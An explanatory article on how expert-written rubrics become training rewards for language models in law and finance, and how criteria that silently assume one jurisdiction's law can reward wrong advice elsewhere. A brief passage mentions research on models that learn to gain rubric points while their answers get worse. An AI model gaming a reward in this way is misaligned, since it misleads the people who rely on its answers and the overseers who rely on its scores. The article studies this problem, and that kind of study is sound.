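# Jurisdiction and professional standards in rubric rewards for law and finance

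## How expert-written criteria become a training reward

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on criteria that working professionals write. A lawyer or financial analyst writes a realistic question and a rubric, which lists what a good answer would contain and what it should avoid. Each item in the rubric is a criterion, a statement that an answer either meets or fails to meet. A second language model checks answers against the rubric, and a short calculation turns the result into a number called the rubric reward. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely.

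The method can be applied to subjects where no program can look up the right answer, such as law and finance. In both, the right answer often depends on where the client lives. Notice periods, inheritance shares and the duties of a financial adviser differ from country to country, so a criterion that a lawyer writes correctly for one country can reward a wrong answer for a client in another.

### Why legal and financial answers need a rubric

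A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm requires only a score for each answer, not an example answer to copy.

The best-known successes came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can score an answer by checking whether the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a correct answer earns a positive reward and any other answer earns zero.

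Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *LexReward* that a model can reach the right conclusion in a legal opinion while leaving out decisive facts or citing the wrong statute. Checking only the conclusion would miss these errors. Finance has the same problem. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), who work at the investment company Vanguard, study how to reword a customer's question for a document search. They argue that even in this modest task, only an expert can tell a good rewording from a bad one, because the difference depends on regulatory nuance and the institution's own vocabulary, and the expert's judgment is a matter of degree. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which presents a way to generate financial rubrics automatically, argues that the standard for a good answer varies between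 financial institutions, so no single answer key could serve them all.

Training produces far too many answers for experts to grade each one. Instead, an expert writes the criteria once, as a rubric, and a language model uses them to grade the answers.

### From criteria to a score

The word "rubric" comes from education, where a rubric tells examiners what to look for. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, written in ordinary language, that graders can check separately and reproducibly.

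The expert gives each criterion a weight. Positive weights mark things a good answer should contain, and negative weights mark errors, with larger numbers for graver matters. A judge model, which is a language model that decides which criteria an answer meets, then goes through the list. The usual score formula, which Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, apply to legal and financial answers with weights from −10 to +10, is

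$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and m is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The numerator adds up the weights of all the criteria the answer meets, including the negative ones. The denominator is the highest total an answer could earn, which puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that makes errors and meets few positive criteria can score below zero.

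Suppose a retired client asks whether to put all her savings into the bonds of one company, and a model produces four answers, A to D. An invented rubric for the question might have these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that she could lose most of her savings if the company fails | +10 | met | – | met | – |
| Asks when she will need the money | +6 | met | met | – | – |
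| Compares the plan with a fund that holds many bonds | +4 | – | met | – | – |
| States that the company's bonds cannot lose value | −8 | – | met | – | met |
| **Score (total ÷ 20)** | | **0.80** | **0.10** | **0.50** | **−0.40** |

The positive weights add up to 20 points. Answer A scores 16. Answer B earns 10 points for two sensible remarks but loses 8 for a false and dangerous one, so it scores 2 out of 20.

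Most work on rubric rewards then uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares the answers to one question with each other. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so A gets about +1.22, C +0.56, B −0.33 and D −1.44. Training makes A and C more likely and B and D less likely, even though B's original score is above zero.

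This result depends heavily on the weights. If the expert had given the false statement a weight of −1 instead of −8, B would have scored 0.45, above the group average of 0.425, and training would have reinforced an answer that tells a pensioner her bonds cannot lose value. In a plain weighted sum, small merits can outweigh a serious fault if the weights are wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a Huawei study of models that answer questions about images, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) guard against this by setting the whole reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion.

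Partial credit can also help a model learn from hard questions. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if a model succeeds on a question one time in ten, about 43% of groups of eight answers contain no success. Under an all-or-nothing reward, every answer in such a group gets the same score, so the algorithm has no differences to learn from. In their experiment, a graded reward that combined expert criteria with search results gave usable differences in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for an all-or-nothing reward.

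The algorithm receives a single number for the entire answer and applies the same signal to every word, raising or lowering its probability. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes this about a reward with the same signed weights and denominator. The algorithm cannot tie a word to the criterion that earned the credit, so everything else in a high-scoring answer also becomes more likely, including an unstated assumption about which country's law applies.

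### What the judge model checks

The judge model reads the question, the answer and a criterion, and returns "met" or "unmet". It does not need to assess whether the criterion is good law.

That narrowness is deliberate. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, a paper from the data company Surge AI, advise rubric writers to put the correct answer in the criterion so that the judge model can compare texts instead of relying on its memory. They also test each criterion before use. The writer grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge model gives the same verdict, then edits the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checks that the model's verdict changes too. One criterion that required a poem to "avoid alliteration" failed the test because the judge model flagged the words "his heart", so the writer had to specify what kind of alliteration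 was meant.

Such tests show whether the writer and the judge model read a sentence the same way, but not whether the sentence is true or in which jurisdictions it is true. To check that, Surge AI has a second expert review the rubric and a senior reviewer settle disagreements. If both experts trained in the same legal system, a rule that applies only in that system will look right to both.

### "Rubrics as Rewards" and what followed

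Before 2025, researchers had already trained models against broad written principles. *EvoRS* (2026) describes the move from those principles to rubrics for individual tasks. The usual starting point for the newer method is *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. Until then, rubrics had mainly been used to grade finished models, but Gunjal and colleagues used them to produce the reward during reinforcement learning.

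The training data included about 20,000 questions in medicine and a similar number in science. OpenAI models, rather than human experts, wrote most of the rubrics. They worked from a reference answer to each question and sorted the criteria into "essential", "important", "optional" and "pitfall". The model being trained, the small Qwen2.5-7B, gave 16 answers to each question, or about 320,000 answers in one pass through the medical set. Another OpenAI model judged the answers.

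The team compared two ways of calculating the reward. In the explicit version, the judge model marked each criterion and a formula added up the weights. This formula differed slightly from the one above because it divided by the sum of all the weights and gave credit for avoiding errors, with pitfalls worded positively ("the response avoids misinformation"). In the implicit version, the judge model read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best. Compared with training on a judge model's overall mark without any rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its advantage was much smaller when the judge model in the comparison had no rubric but could see the reference answer.

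Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of generic criteria. Expert knowledge also helped. In a separate medical comparison, rubrics that models wrote without a reference answer led to a score of 32.0%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics they wrote with one and 34.8% for rubrics physicians wrote. So the gains depend on specific content from someone who knows the subject, and in law that content is usually the rules of a particular jurisdiction. Gunjal and colleagues tested neither law nor finance, however, so their results are not direct evidence about either.

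Later researchers have changed the rubrics, the scoring and the subjects. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains models to search the web and write long answers with citations, using rubrics that change during training. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses models that learn to gain points while their answers get worse, and merges 20 to 30 narrow criteria into two to five broad ones to make this harder. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on roughly 900 tasks with expert rubrics and raised the share of criteria it met on unseen tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as a model some sixty times its size without this training.

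Rubrics are now used as training rewards in law and finance too. Bansal and colleagues condensed experts' comments on about 100 reworded questions into a four-criterion rubric and used it to train a model, though the questions came from a general-knowledge collection, not from Vanguard's customers. Cai and colleagues built rubrics for Chinese legal answers, trained separate reward models on the scores, and used those models to improve legal writing and reasoning.

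### Benchmark rubrics and training rubrics

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing finished models. Its rubrics have the same form as those used in training: a question, criteria, perhaps weights, and a judge model. The only difference is that training uses the score to change the model instead of reporting it in a table.

The same rubric can therefore be used for both testing and training, and several teams have done this. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others. One variant of the training used the physicians' own criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller trial with 402 tasks from a published test of how well models follow instructions. After training on four fifths of the tasks, the model's average score on the remaining fifth rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

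When a judge model misapplies a criterion on a benchmark, as Yu and colleagues observe, the mistake adds noise to a fixed set of answers. In training, however, a systematic mistake becomes an incentive, because the model produces more of whatever earned the undeserved credit. The same applies to mistakes in the criteria themselves. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a rubric which omits an important requirement can yield a misleading reward even when the judge model's comments read well. A legal rubric would have this flaw if it had no criterion for whether the answer applies the right country's law.

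Most of the rubrics that leading laboratories train on are unpublished, so outsiders can seldom inspect them as they can benchmark rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues did release their training rubrics, but Surge AI's practice is probably closer to the commercial norm. It published 75 benchmark tasks with 1,559 criteria, and its data statement lists no release of the 1,000 training tasks that the same process produced. Recruiters offer a civil-rights attorney $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars for such criteria. It describes a project on which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Managers did not tell one of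 them what the project was for or whose model she was training, and referred to the buyer only as "the client".

Published rubrics are therefore the best available guide to the private ones. They show what such criteria look like, but not how many of the private criteria rest on American, Chinese or German law.

### Jurisdiction and professional standards

A jurisdiction is a territory or authority with its own body of law or regulation, such as Germany, California or the European Union. A professional standard is a rule or accepted practice that a competent lawyer, adviser or accountant in a given jurisdiction has to follow.

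Rubrics openly include legal and professional standards. Chen and colleagues have a category for criteria drawn from legal statutes or financial guidelines, which they place among the criteria that stay the same across diverse tasks. These criteria may hold across tasks, but they often differ between countries. For example, part of Cai and colleagues' reward rises as an answer's vocabulary and sentence structure get closer to those of real Chinese court documents. That is a reasonable aim for a Chinese legal assistant, but it would be a strange one for a Brazilian assistant.

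A criterion written for one jurisdiction can reward bad advice in another. One published task of Akyürek and colleagues concerns a man in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer from his driveway and faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. His lawyer asks for the best defence before trial. One criterion, with the maximum weight of +10, credits an answer that recommends dismissing the indictment because it violates the free-speech protections of the First Amendment to the US Constitution. This is a proper argument in New Hampshire. If the same events happened in Munich, the First Amendment would not bind the German court, and resting the defence on it would be bad advice, but the criterion would still award ten points.

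## When a correct professional answer depends on jurisdiction

An answer is jurisdiction-bound if its correctness changes when the governing law (the body of law that applies to the facts) changes but the facts stay the same. A reader can test this by replacing one country's law with another's, keeping the client, events and question the same, and checking whether a competent professional should answer differently.

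Suppose a 16-year-old girl buys a membership on a website, and her mother asks a chatbot whether the contract is binding. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models compare legal systems, gives three answers to a similar case. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether the girl's guardian ratifies it. Under California law, the girl may be able to cancel it herself. Under German law, it may need her legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards.

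The answer varies more between jurisdictions when the mother's question is more specific. If she asks only whether the family has some way out of the contract, the answer is probably yes in all three places. If she asks what happens when nobody does anything, the answer differs, because the Californian contract stands until the girl cancels it, while the German one does not bind her until a parent approves. Rubrics tend to reward this kind of detail, so a criterion can depend on jurisdiction even when the general advice is the same everywhere.

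New York's courts use much the same test. In *St. Paul Fire & Mar. Ins. Co. v Getty Props. Corp* (2024), the Appellate Division, Second Department, repeated that a judge must first find out whether the laws of the places involved actually conflict, a rule it took from the New York Court of Appeals' 1993 decision in *Matter of Allstate Ins. Co. (Stolarz)*. Two legal systems can look different and still require the same answer to a question. In *Stolarz*, an insurer wanted to subtract an offset from the limit stated in a policy. Two lower courts held that New York and New Jersey law conflicted on the point and applied New York's. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reread the two laws, found no conflict and reversed.

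The test needs one refinement because facts also decide which law governs, and moving the girl from Munich to Los Angeles changes one of them. The test should hold fixed the facts that would matter under any law, such as her age, the price and what she agreed to, and vary those that select the governing law, such as where she lives or which law the contract names. Lawyers call these last facts connecting factors.

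### What does not count

Professionals in the same jurisdiction often disagree. The three New York courts in *Stolarz* compared the same two bodies of law and reached different conclusions, although the governing law had not changed. Naming the jurisdiction in a criterion would not resolve such a disagreement. The criterion's writer would have to accept either view or wait for a higher court to settle the matter.

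Law also changes over time. The international accounting standard on inventories, IAS 2, allowed a method called last-in, first-out until a 2003 revision removed it. Advice that a company could use this method under IAS 2 was right in 2002 but is wrong now. A comparison between countries therefore has to use their laws as of the same date.

Differences of style also don't make an answer depend on jurisdiction. For example, a lawyer in Berlin and a lawyer in Boston might give a client the same advice in letters of different lengths. Style makes the answer depend on jurisdiction only where the form of a document has legal consequences, such as when a court rejects a filing that lacks a required heading.

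### How courts settle the governing law

Every legal system has choice-of-law rules for deciding which country's or state's law applies to a dispute with links to more than one. A court uses its own choice-of-law rules, which may require it to apply foreign law.

For contracts, courts in every EU country except Denmark follow the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I. The court first looks for a law that the parties chose. If they chose none, it applies a default that depends on the type of contract:

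| Contract | Governing law if the parties chose none |
|---|---|
| Sale of goods between businesses | Country of the seller's head office |
| Services for a business | Country of the provider's head office |
| Purchase by a consumer from a trader who operates in, or aims its business at, the consumer's country | Country where the consumer lives |
| Employment | Country where the employee usually works |
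| Lease of a building | Country where the building stands |

The defaults have exceptions. For most of these contracts, another country's law applies if the contract is clearly much more closely connected to that country. For a holiday let of up to six months, the law of the landlord's home country applies if the tenant lives in the same country.

Once New York judges have found an actual conflict of laws, they instead weigh where the parties negotiated, signed and performed the contract, where its subject matter is located, and where the parties live or do business. In the 2024 case, Getty Properties faced lawsuits that had started in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland, and argued that each state's own law should decide whether its insurers had to pay. The Appellate Division, Second Department, agreed with the insurers that New York law should apply throughout. Because the policies covered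 risks in many states, the court used Getty's principal place of business, New York, as a proxy for the location of the risk.

More than one country's law can govern a single dispute. The European Union's Rome I Regulation mostly doesn't cover whether a person is old enough to make a contract, so each country's own choice-of-law rules determine which law applies to that question. German law might therefore govern the terms of the girl's membership while another country's law determines whether she could agree to them. Rome I gives the seller some protection if both were in the same country and she is old enough under its law. She can then rely on a foreign age rule only if the seller knew about her incapacity or missed it through carelessness.

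### Rules, procedure and the adviser's position

Advice can vary between jurisdictions because three kinds of rules can differ. Substantive rules determine who owes what to whom. Procedural rules determine which court hears a claim, which forms are required and what deadlines apply. Professional rules determine what duties the adviser owes the client and whether the adviser is licensed to advise at all.

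The law that governs a contract and the rules of court procedure can come from different places in one case. A court in Munich that applies New York law to a contract still runs the trial under German procedure, because Rome I does not extend to evidence and procedure. A client who asks "how long do I have?" may therefore need to know deadlines under both laws. New York law would set the time limit for bringing the contract claim, because under Rome I that limit belongs to the law that governs the contract. German law would set the deadline for answering the court's letters.

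Licensing rules separately limit what an adviser may do. The Getty ruling lists some lawyers as "pro hac vice", which means that a court has let a lawyer from elsewhere appear in a single case. Those lawyers may have known New York law well, but they needed permission to argue it. A criterion that rewards an answer for drafting a document or recommending an investment can therefore be right about the substance and still reward something that the user's adviser is not allowed to do.

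### Three kinds of criterion

The same test works on a single rubric criterion. A reviewer keeps the question and the criterion, changes the governing law, and checks whether an answer that meets the criterion still deserves the points. Some criteria are true everywhere, and others are true once the question names a jurisdiction. The troublesome ones are true in only one jurisdiction, which neither the question nor the criterion mentions.

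*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample task from the APEX test whose criteria are correct in any jurisdiction. An investment firm is considering buying a European distributor of heating and cooling supplies. The model must calculate the investors' return if the firm sells the business in the 2028 financial year for 15 times its annual operating earnings, and if it sells a year later for 16 times. For the earlier sale, one criterion requires an annual return of 29.79%, with anything from 29.49% to 30.09% accepted, and another requires the model to find that investors get back 2.84 times their money. For the later sale, the figures are 27.36% and 3.35 times.

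These numbers fit together by simple arithmetic. If investors pay once and receive everything at the end, the annual return r over n years satisfies

$$(1+r)^n = \text{money returned} \div \text{money invested}$$

An r of 29.79% over four years gives 1.2979⁴ ≈ 2.84, and an r of 27.36% over five years gives 1.2736⁵ ≈ 3.35. The extra year brings in more money but at a lower annual rate.

The answer to this question doesn't depend on any country's law, because the question specifies every assumption that might otherwise vary. Investors first recover their capital, then earn 8% a year on it. The distributor's managers get 5% of the remaining profit, and the investment firm takes a 20% share before the rest goes to the investors. The question also specifies the date of sale within the year and the rounding. A follow-up question about the tax on the firm's 20% share, however, would depend on jurisdiction.

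Accounting for inventory shows how a criterion can depend on a named set of rules. Suppose a shop buys 100 lamps at $10 each and later another 100 at $14, then sells 100 of them at $20. The lamps are identical, so the accountant needs a convention for which ones the shop has sold:

| Convention | Cost of lamps sold | Profit | Value of lamps left | US rules | IAS 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in, first-out | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,400 | allowed | allowed |
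| Weighted average | $1,200 | $800 | $1,200 | allowed | allowed |
| Last-in, first-out (LIFO) | $1,400 | $600 | $1,000 | allowed | barred |

The IFRS Foundation oversees the international accounting standards that many countries outside the United States use. Its *IAS 2 Inventories* (2026) allows only FIFO and weighted average cost for interchangeable goods. A criterion that requires a profit of $600 is therefore correct for a company that has chosen LIFO under US rules, but wrong for any company that follows IAS 2.

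Professionals have argued about LIFO on its merits. The IFRS Foundation's *Basis for Conclusions on IAS 2 Inventories* (2022) records how the board that writes the standards responded to arguments for LIFO. Some said LIFO partly corrects profits for rising prices, and the board replied that it also leaves old prices on the balance sheet, as with the $10 lamps above. Others pointed to heaps of coal, where workers take the newest material first. The board thought a method based on the actual physical flow could handle those cases without LIFO.

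The strongest practical reason to use LIFO is that it lowers taxable profit in the United States when prices rise, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. To get this saving, a company must generally use LIFO in its financial statements too, according to a 2020 IRS training document. The international board knew that some countries had such rules, but held that tax advantages could not justify an inferior accounting method. An American accountant who recommends LIFO and a German accountant who rules it out for accounts under IAS 2 can therefore both be giving competent advice.

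One rubric can mix criteria that hold anywhere with criteria that depend on which rules apply. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave every invented company in their test US accounting rules. In one task about a law firm's books, a criterion requires the total of certain contract lawyers' fees, $23,500, which is simple addition and would be the same anywhere. Another criterion requires the answer to flag that the firm may have recorded those fees as an expense when it should have recorded an asset. Whether that is correct depends on the firm's written method and the accounting rules it follows.

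The girl's membership gives the clearest view of a silently local criterion:

| Criterion | Kind, if the question names no place |
|---|---|
| States that the girl can cancel the contract herself | Silently local |
| States that under California law the girl can cancel the contract herself | Names its jurisdiction, but may not fit the user |
| States that the answer depends on where the girl lives, or asks where she lives | True everywhere |

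Adding "under California law" makes the criterion true, but to make it useful, the question has to name the jurisdiction too. If the family lives in Munich, the criterion rewards a correct statement about the wrong law. The First Amendment criterion in the New Hampshire wiretapping task is sound because the question names the state. It becomes a problem if a model applies what it learned there to questions that name another place, or none.

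A criterion can be well written even if it assumes one jurisdiction's law without saying so. Bencheck and colleagues require each criterion to be objective, specific and self-contained, and "States that the girl can cancel the contract herself" meets all three requirements.

### Hard cases

A contract may name its own governing law. If a Spanish manufacturer and a Polish wholesaler agree on Swiss law, knowing where they are based will not reveal which law governs. The clause is itself a connecting factor, so one can still apply the test by changing the law it names and seeing whether the advice changes. But under the European Union's Rome I Regulation, an employee who usually works in France keeps the protections that French law does not let the parties waive, even if the contract chooses New York law. The same goes for consumers covered by the home-country rule. A good answer may therefore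 have to compare the chosen law with the law that would have applied without the clause.

International sales raise a different difficulty because many countries share one law. The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) applies to sales between businesses in different member countries unless the parties exclude it. It had 97 members by November 2023, according to the Institute of International Commercial Law. The CISG is part of each member's own law. Galligan (2013) points out that it is New York's law for international sales between businesses in member countries.

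In *BP Oil International, Ltd. v. Empresa Estatal Petroleos de Ecuador* (2003), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered a dispute over a gasoline sale. BP sold 140,000 barrels to Ecuador's state oil company, PetroEcuador, under a contract that named "Laws of the Republic of Ecuador". A testing company approved the gasoline in Texas, but when the ship arrived, it contained more gum, a residue, than the contract allowed. PetroEcuador refused the cargo, and BP resold it at a loss of about $2 million.

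The trial court applied Ecuador's domestic sales law, which it read as requiring the seller to deliver goods of the agreed quality at the destination, and ruled for PetroEcuador. The appeal court reversed that ruling. Both countries had joined the CISG, so a clause choosing Ecuador's law included the convention. The contract also used the trade term "CFR", under which the risk of damage passed to the buyer when the gasoline crossed the ship's rail in Texas. BP had therefore met its obligations unless it knew that the gasoline was defective, and the court sent that question back for trial.

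A criterion that named Ecuador would still have been incomplete, because Ecuador has one law for domestic sales and another for many international ones. Changing the buyer's country does not always change the answer. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2026) lists Germany and China as members of the convention, so a German or Chinese buyer would have faced the same rule about risk. The United Kingdom has never joined, so with a British buyer, the companies' locations alone would not have made the convention apply. The choice between domestic laws would then have mattered again.

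Courts can apply the same UN sales convention differently. Several require a clear agreement to exclude it, but UNCITRAL's case digest records one court that thought a choice-of-law clause was enough. Gillette and Walt (2017) report that courts have largely settled on requiring evidence that the parties meant to opt out. A separate UN convention sets time limits for suing, and the United States has joined it but Germany has not. Two countries may therefore agree on whether a seller is liable but disagree on how long the buyer has to sue.

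Getty needed a single governing law because a court had to decide which state's law applied to its insurance, but a client with ties to two countries can be subject to both countries' rules at once. The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201550031* (2015) describes an American manufacturer that used LIFO for most of its inventory when calculating US tax, while its foreign parent published worldwide accounts under its own country's accounting rules. Each set of rules applied to a different report, so the correct answer to "How should we value our inventory?" depends on which report the company means.

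Sometimes the right response is to ask the user a question first. If the mother has not said where her daughter lives and the advice depends on it, a careful lawyer in Beijing, Los Angeles or Berlin would want to know before advising her. The lawyer can skip the question where the likely laws agree, which is what New York's first step checks. An answer that gives the result for each likely place may also serve her well.

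Other facts are sometimes more useful than the user's location. For an employee, it helps to know where the work usually takes place. For a business buyer, it helps to know where the seller has its head office, and whether the contract names a law or excludes the CISG.

A rubric credits a clarifying question only if its writer planned for one. Benchek and colleagues excluded tasks that need a person to reply midway, and acknowledge that this leaves out a skill accountants use constantly, knowing when to ask instead of assuming. Suppose a rubric used in training had only one criterion for the mother's question, "States that the girl can cancel the contract herself". An answer that asked where she lived would score 0 and an answer that guessed California would score 1, so training would make the guess more likely.

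## Where common-law and civil-law systems require opposite answers

Most legal systems belong mainly to either the common-law or the civil-law family. Common law developed in England and also prevails in the United States, Australia and most of Canada. Civil law prevails in most of continental Europe, Latin America and parts of Asia. In a common-law country, the rulings of higher courts bind lower courts, so a lawyer may find the governing rule in a case. In a civil-law country, the legislature sets out the main rules in a code, and a ruling formally settles only the dispute before the court. Article 5 of the French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules.

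Common-law and civil-law lawyers also learn to reason differently. If a seller breaks off negotiations at the last minute, a lawyer in London looks for earlier cases with similar facts and argues that the seller's conduct resembles or differs from them. A lawyer in Munich starts with the sections of the code that could give the buyer a claim, splits them into conditions and checks each against the facts. Swiss law schools teach this deductive method too, as Fan, Ni and colleagues explain in *LEXAM* (2025), a test built from Zurich law exams.

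Common-law and civil-law systems both use statutes and case law. The British Parliament and the US Congress pass long statutes, and German lawyers closely read the decisions of their Federal Court of Justice. German courts themselves developed liability for misconduct during contract negotiations. The legislature wrote it into the Civil Code only in 2002, partly to make it easier for other European countries to adopt, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Culpa in Contrahendo*.

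### Four pairs of criteria

Suppose lawyers from the two families each write a criterion for the same four questions, none of which names a country:

| Question | English or US criterion | German or French criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Can the seller walk away from our negotiations? | England: states that either side may break off at any time and for any reason | France: states that a party who breaks off in bad faith must pay the other side's wasted costs |
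| Our contract sets a huge payment for late delivery. Does it count? | England: states that a court will refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest | France: states that a court will enforce the clause but may reduce an excessive sum |
| The seller is late with our goods. What can we claim? | US: advises claiming money, because courts order delivery only in special cases | Germany: states that the buyer can insist on delivery, and must usually set a deadline before claiming money instead |
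| Can investigators read our emails to the company's own lawyer? | US: states that the law protects emails that seek legal advice | Germany, in an EU competition case: warns that they can, and advises using an outside lawyer |

An answer that meets one of the two criteria in a row will usually miss the other. All eight criteria depend on the law of a particular jurisdiction, but neither the question nor the criterion names it. Each criterion fairly summarizes the law its writer knows, but the exceptions matter a good deal.

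### Good faith in negotiation

The leading English case began in 1987, when Mr and Mrs Miles agreed to sell their photographic processing company and its London premises to the Walford brothers for £2 million. The deal was "subject to contract", so either side could still withdraw before signing. Mr Miles promised to stop dealing with other buyers if the brothers' bank confirmed their loan. The bank did so, but the couple sold for the same price to a company linked to their accountants. The Walfords said the business was worth £3 million and sued for the difference.

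In *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, rejected the claim. Lord Ackner reasoned that a seller under a duty to negotiate in good faith could never know when he was free to stop, and that no court could police his motives. He called such a duty "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". The Lords would have enforced a promise to deal with nobody else for a fixed period, but Mr Miles had not agreed to a fixed period. The brothers kept only the £700 the trial judge had awarded for wasted expenses because Mr Miles had misled them.

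German law starts from the opposite principle. Under section 311(2) of the Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *Division 3. Contractual obligations* (2021), starting negotiations already creates a legal relationship. Section 241(2) can then require each side to take account of the other's interests, and section 280(1) provides damages for a breach, as the University of Konstanz's *Excerpt of the German Civil Code* (2021) shows. German courts still let people leave negotiations, but they generally impose liability when one side led the other to regard the contract as certain and then withdrew without good reason. For contracts that need a notary, such as sales of land, they require an especially serious and usually deliberate breach. The Walfords were buying premises as well as a company, so their claim might have been difficult under German law too.

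French law lets parties start, conduct and end negotiations freely but requires them to act in good faith, according to French Business Law's *Article 1112 of the French Civil Code*. A party at fault in the negotiations does not have to compensate the other side for the profit it expected from the contract or for the lost chance of earning it.

The French Court of Cassation had refused to award compensation for that lost chance in 2003, in a case much like the Walfords'. The clothing company Alain Manoukian was negotiating to buy the shares of a company called Stuck when the shareholders sold to someone else. The court held the shareholders liable for how they broke off the talks but limited the losses they had to compensate (Dupré-Dallemagne, 2004).

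The Walfords would therefore not have recovered their £1 million under Article 1112 either. A French court could have awarded them their wasted costs, which is roughly what they kept in England on a different legal basis. The two criteria in the table describe opposite duties, but on these facts the client would receive about the same amount under either system.

Common-law courts also disagree with each other. In *Channel Home Centers* (1986), a US federal appeals court treated an agreement to negotiate in good faith as enforceable. The Walfords relied on that case, but Lord Ackner rejected its reasoning. Delaware's Supreme Court went further in *SIGA v PharmAthene* (2013), holding that a company that breaks such an agreement may owe the other side's expected profit if the two would otherwise have reached a deal. When the parties have agreed to negotiate in good faith, Delaware courts can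 therefore award the expected profit that French law rules out. An Australian judge, James Allsop, also declined to follow Lord Ackner, according to the case database Unilex.

English courts have since narrowed the rule in *Walford v. Miles* without abandoning it. Tompkinson and Bueno's *Enforcing agreements* (2009) describes Court of Appeal decisions that enforced clauses requiring good-faith negotiation. Mills and Loveridge's *The Uncertain Future of Walford v. Miles* argues that the original reasoning was faulty. But the case still matters. In *Emagine Films Ltd v Mister Smith Entertainment Ltd & Anor* (2019), neither side had cited it, and the High Court judge asked both to address it after the hearing. A sound rubric criterion for English law would therefore credit an answer for checking whether an existing contract requires the parties to negotiate.

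### Penalty clauses

Many contracts fix a sum that a party must pay if it breaks its promise. According to *Enforcement of Penalty Clauses in Civil and Common Law*, common-law courts broadly refuse to enforce a sum that punishes, while civil-law courts enforce it but reduce it if it is grossly excessive.

The English test for penalty clauses changed in 2015 with *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi*. Courts used to ask whether the sum payable on breach was a genuine estimate of the loss. The UK Supreme Court now asks whether it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. On that test, it upheld a clause under which a businessman who broke a promise not to compete could lose up to about $44 million of the price for his shares. In a companion case, it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, although the operator had not lost £85.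 Most American courts still ask whether the sum was reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. A rubric criterion based on that question would be right in much of the United States but out of date in England.

For example, suppose a machine maker promises to pay a factory €500,000 if it delivers late. It delivers late, and the factory loses €40,000. Assume the judge would consider the €500,000 a penalty in England and excessive elsewhere, and would regard €100,000 as appropriate.

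| Law and circumstances | What the factory receives | Why |
|---|---|---|
| England | €40,000 | The clause fails, leaving ordinary damages |
| France | €100,000 | The judge reduces the sum |
| Germany, if the maker is not a merchant | €100,000 | The judge reduces the sum at the maker's request |
| Germany, if the maker is a merchant and negotiated the clause | €500,000 | The Commercial Code rules out the usual reduction |
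| Germany, if the clause is in the factory's standard terms | €40,000 | The clause fails, leaving ordinary damages |

Section 343 of the German Civil Code lets a court reduce a disproportionate penalty (LawEuro, *Title 4. Earnest, contractual penalty*). Section 348 of the Commercial Code removes that protection for merchants who made the promise in the course of business (LawPlayer, *§ 348*). The criterion "states that a court may reduce an excessive penalty" is therefore misleading when both parties are German companies, as is most likely in such a contract. Courts can still reduce the penalty in extreme cases, as the Federal Court of Justice allowed in 2008 under the general duty of good faith.

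When a penalty appears in standard terms, German law can come close to the English result. In 2017, the Federal Court of Justice struck down a flat €2,500 penalty that the publisher of a restaurant voucher book had imposed on restaurants, because the sum was far too high for the most trivial breach it covered (legal database Omnilex, 2017). In October 2025, the same court was still distinguishing true contractual penalties from the fines of sports and other associations, which section 343 does not cover (Omnilex, 2025).

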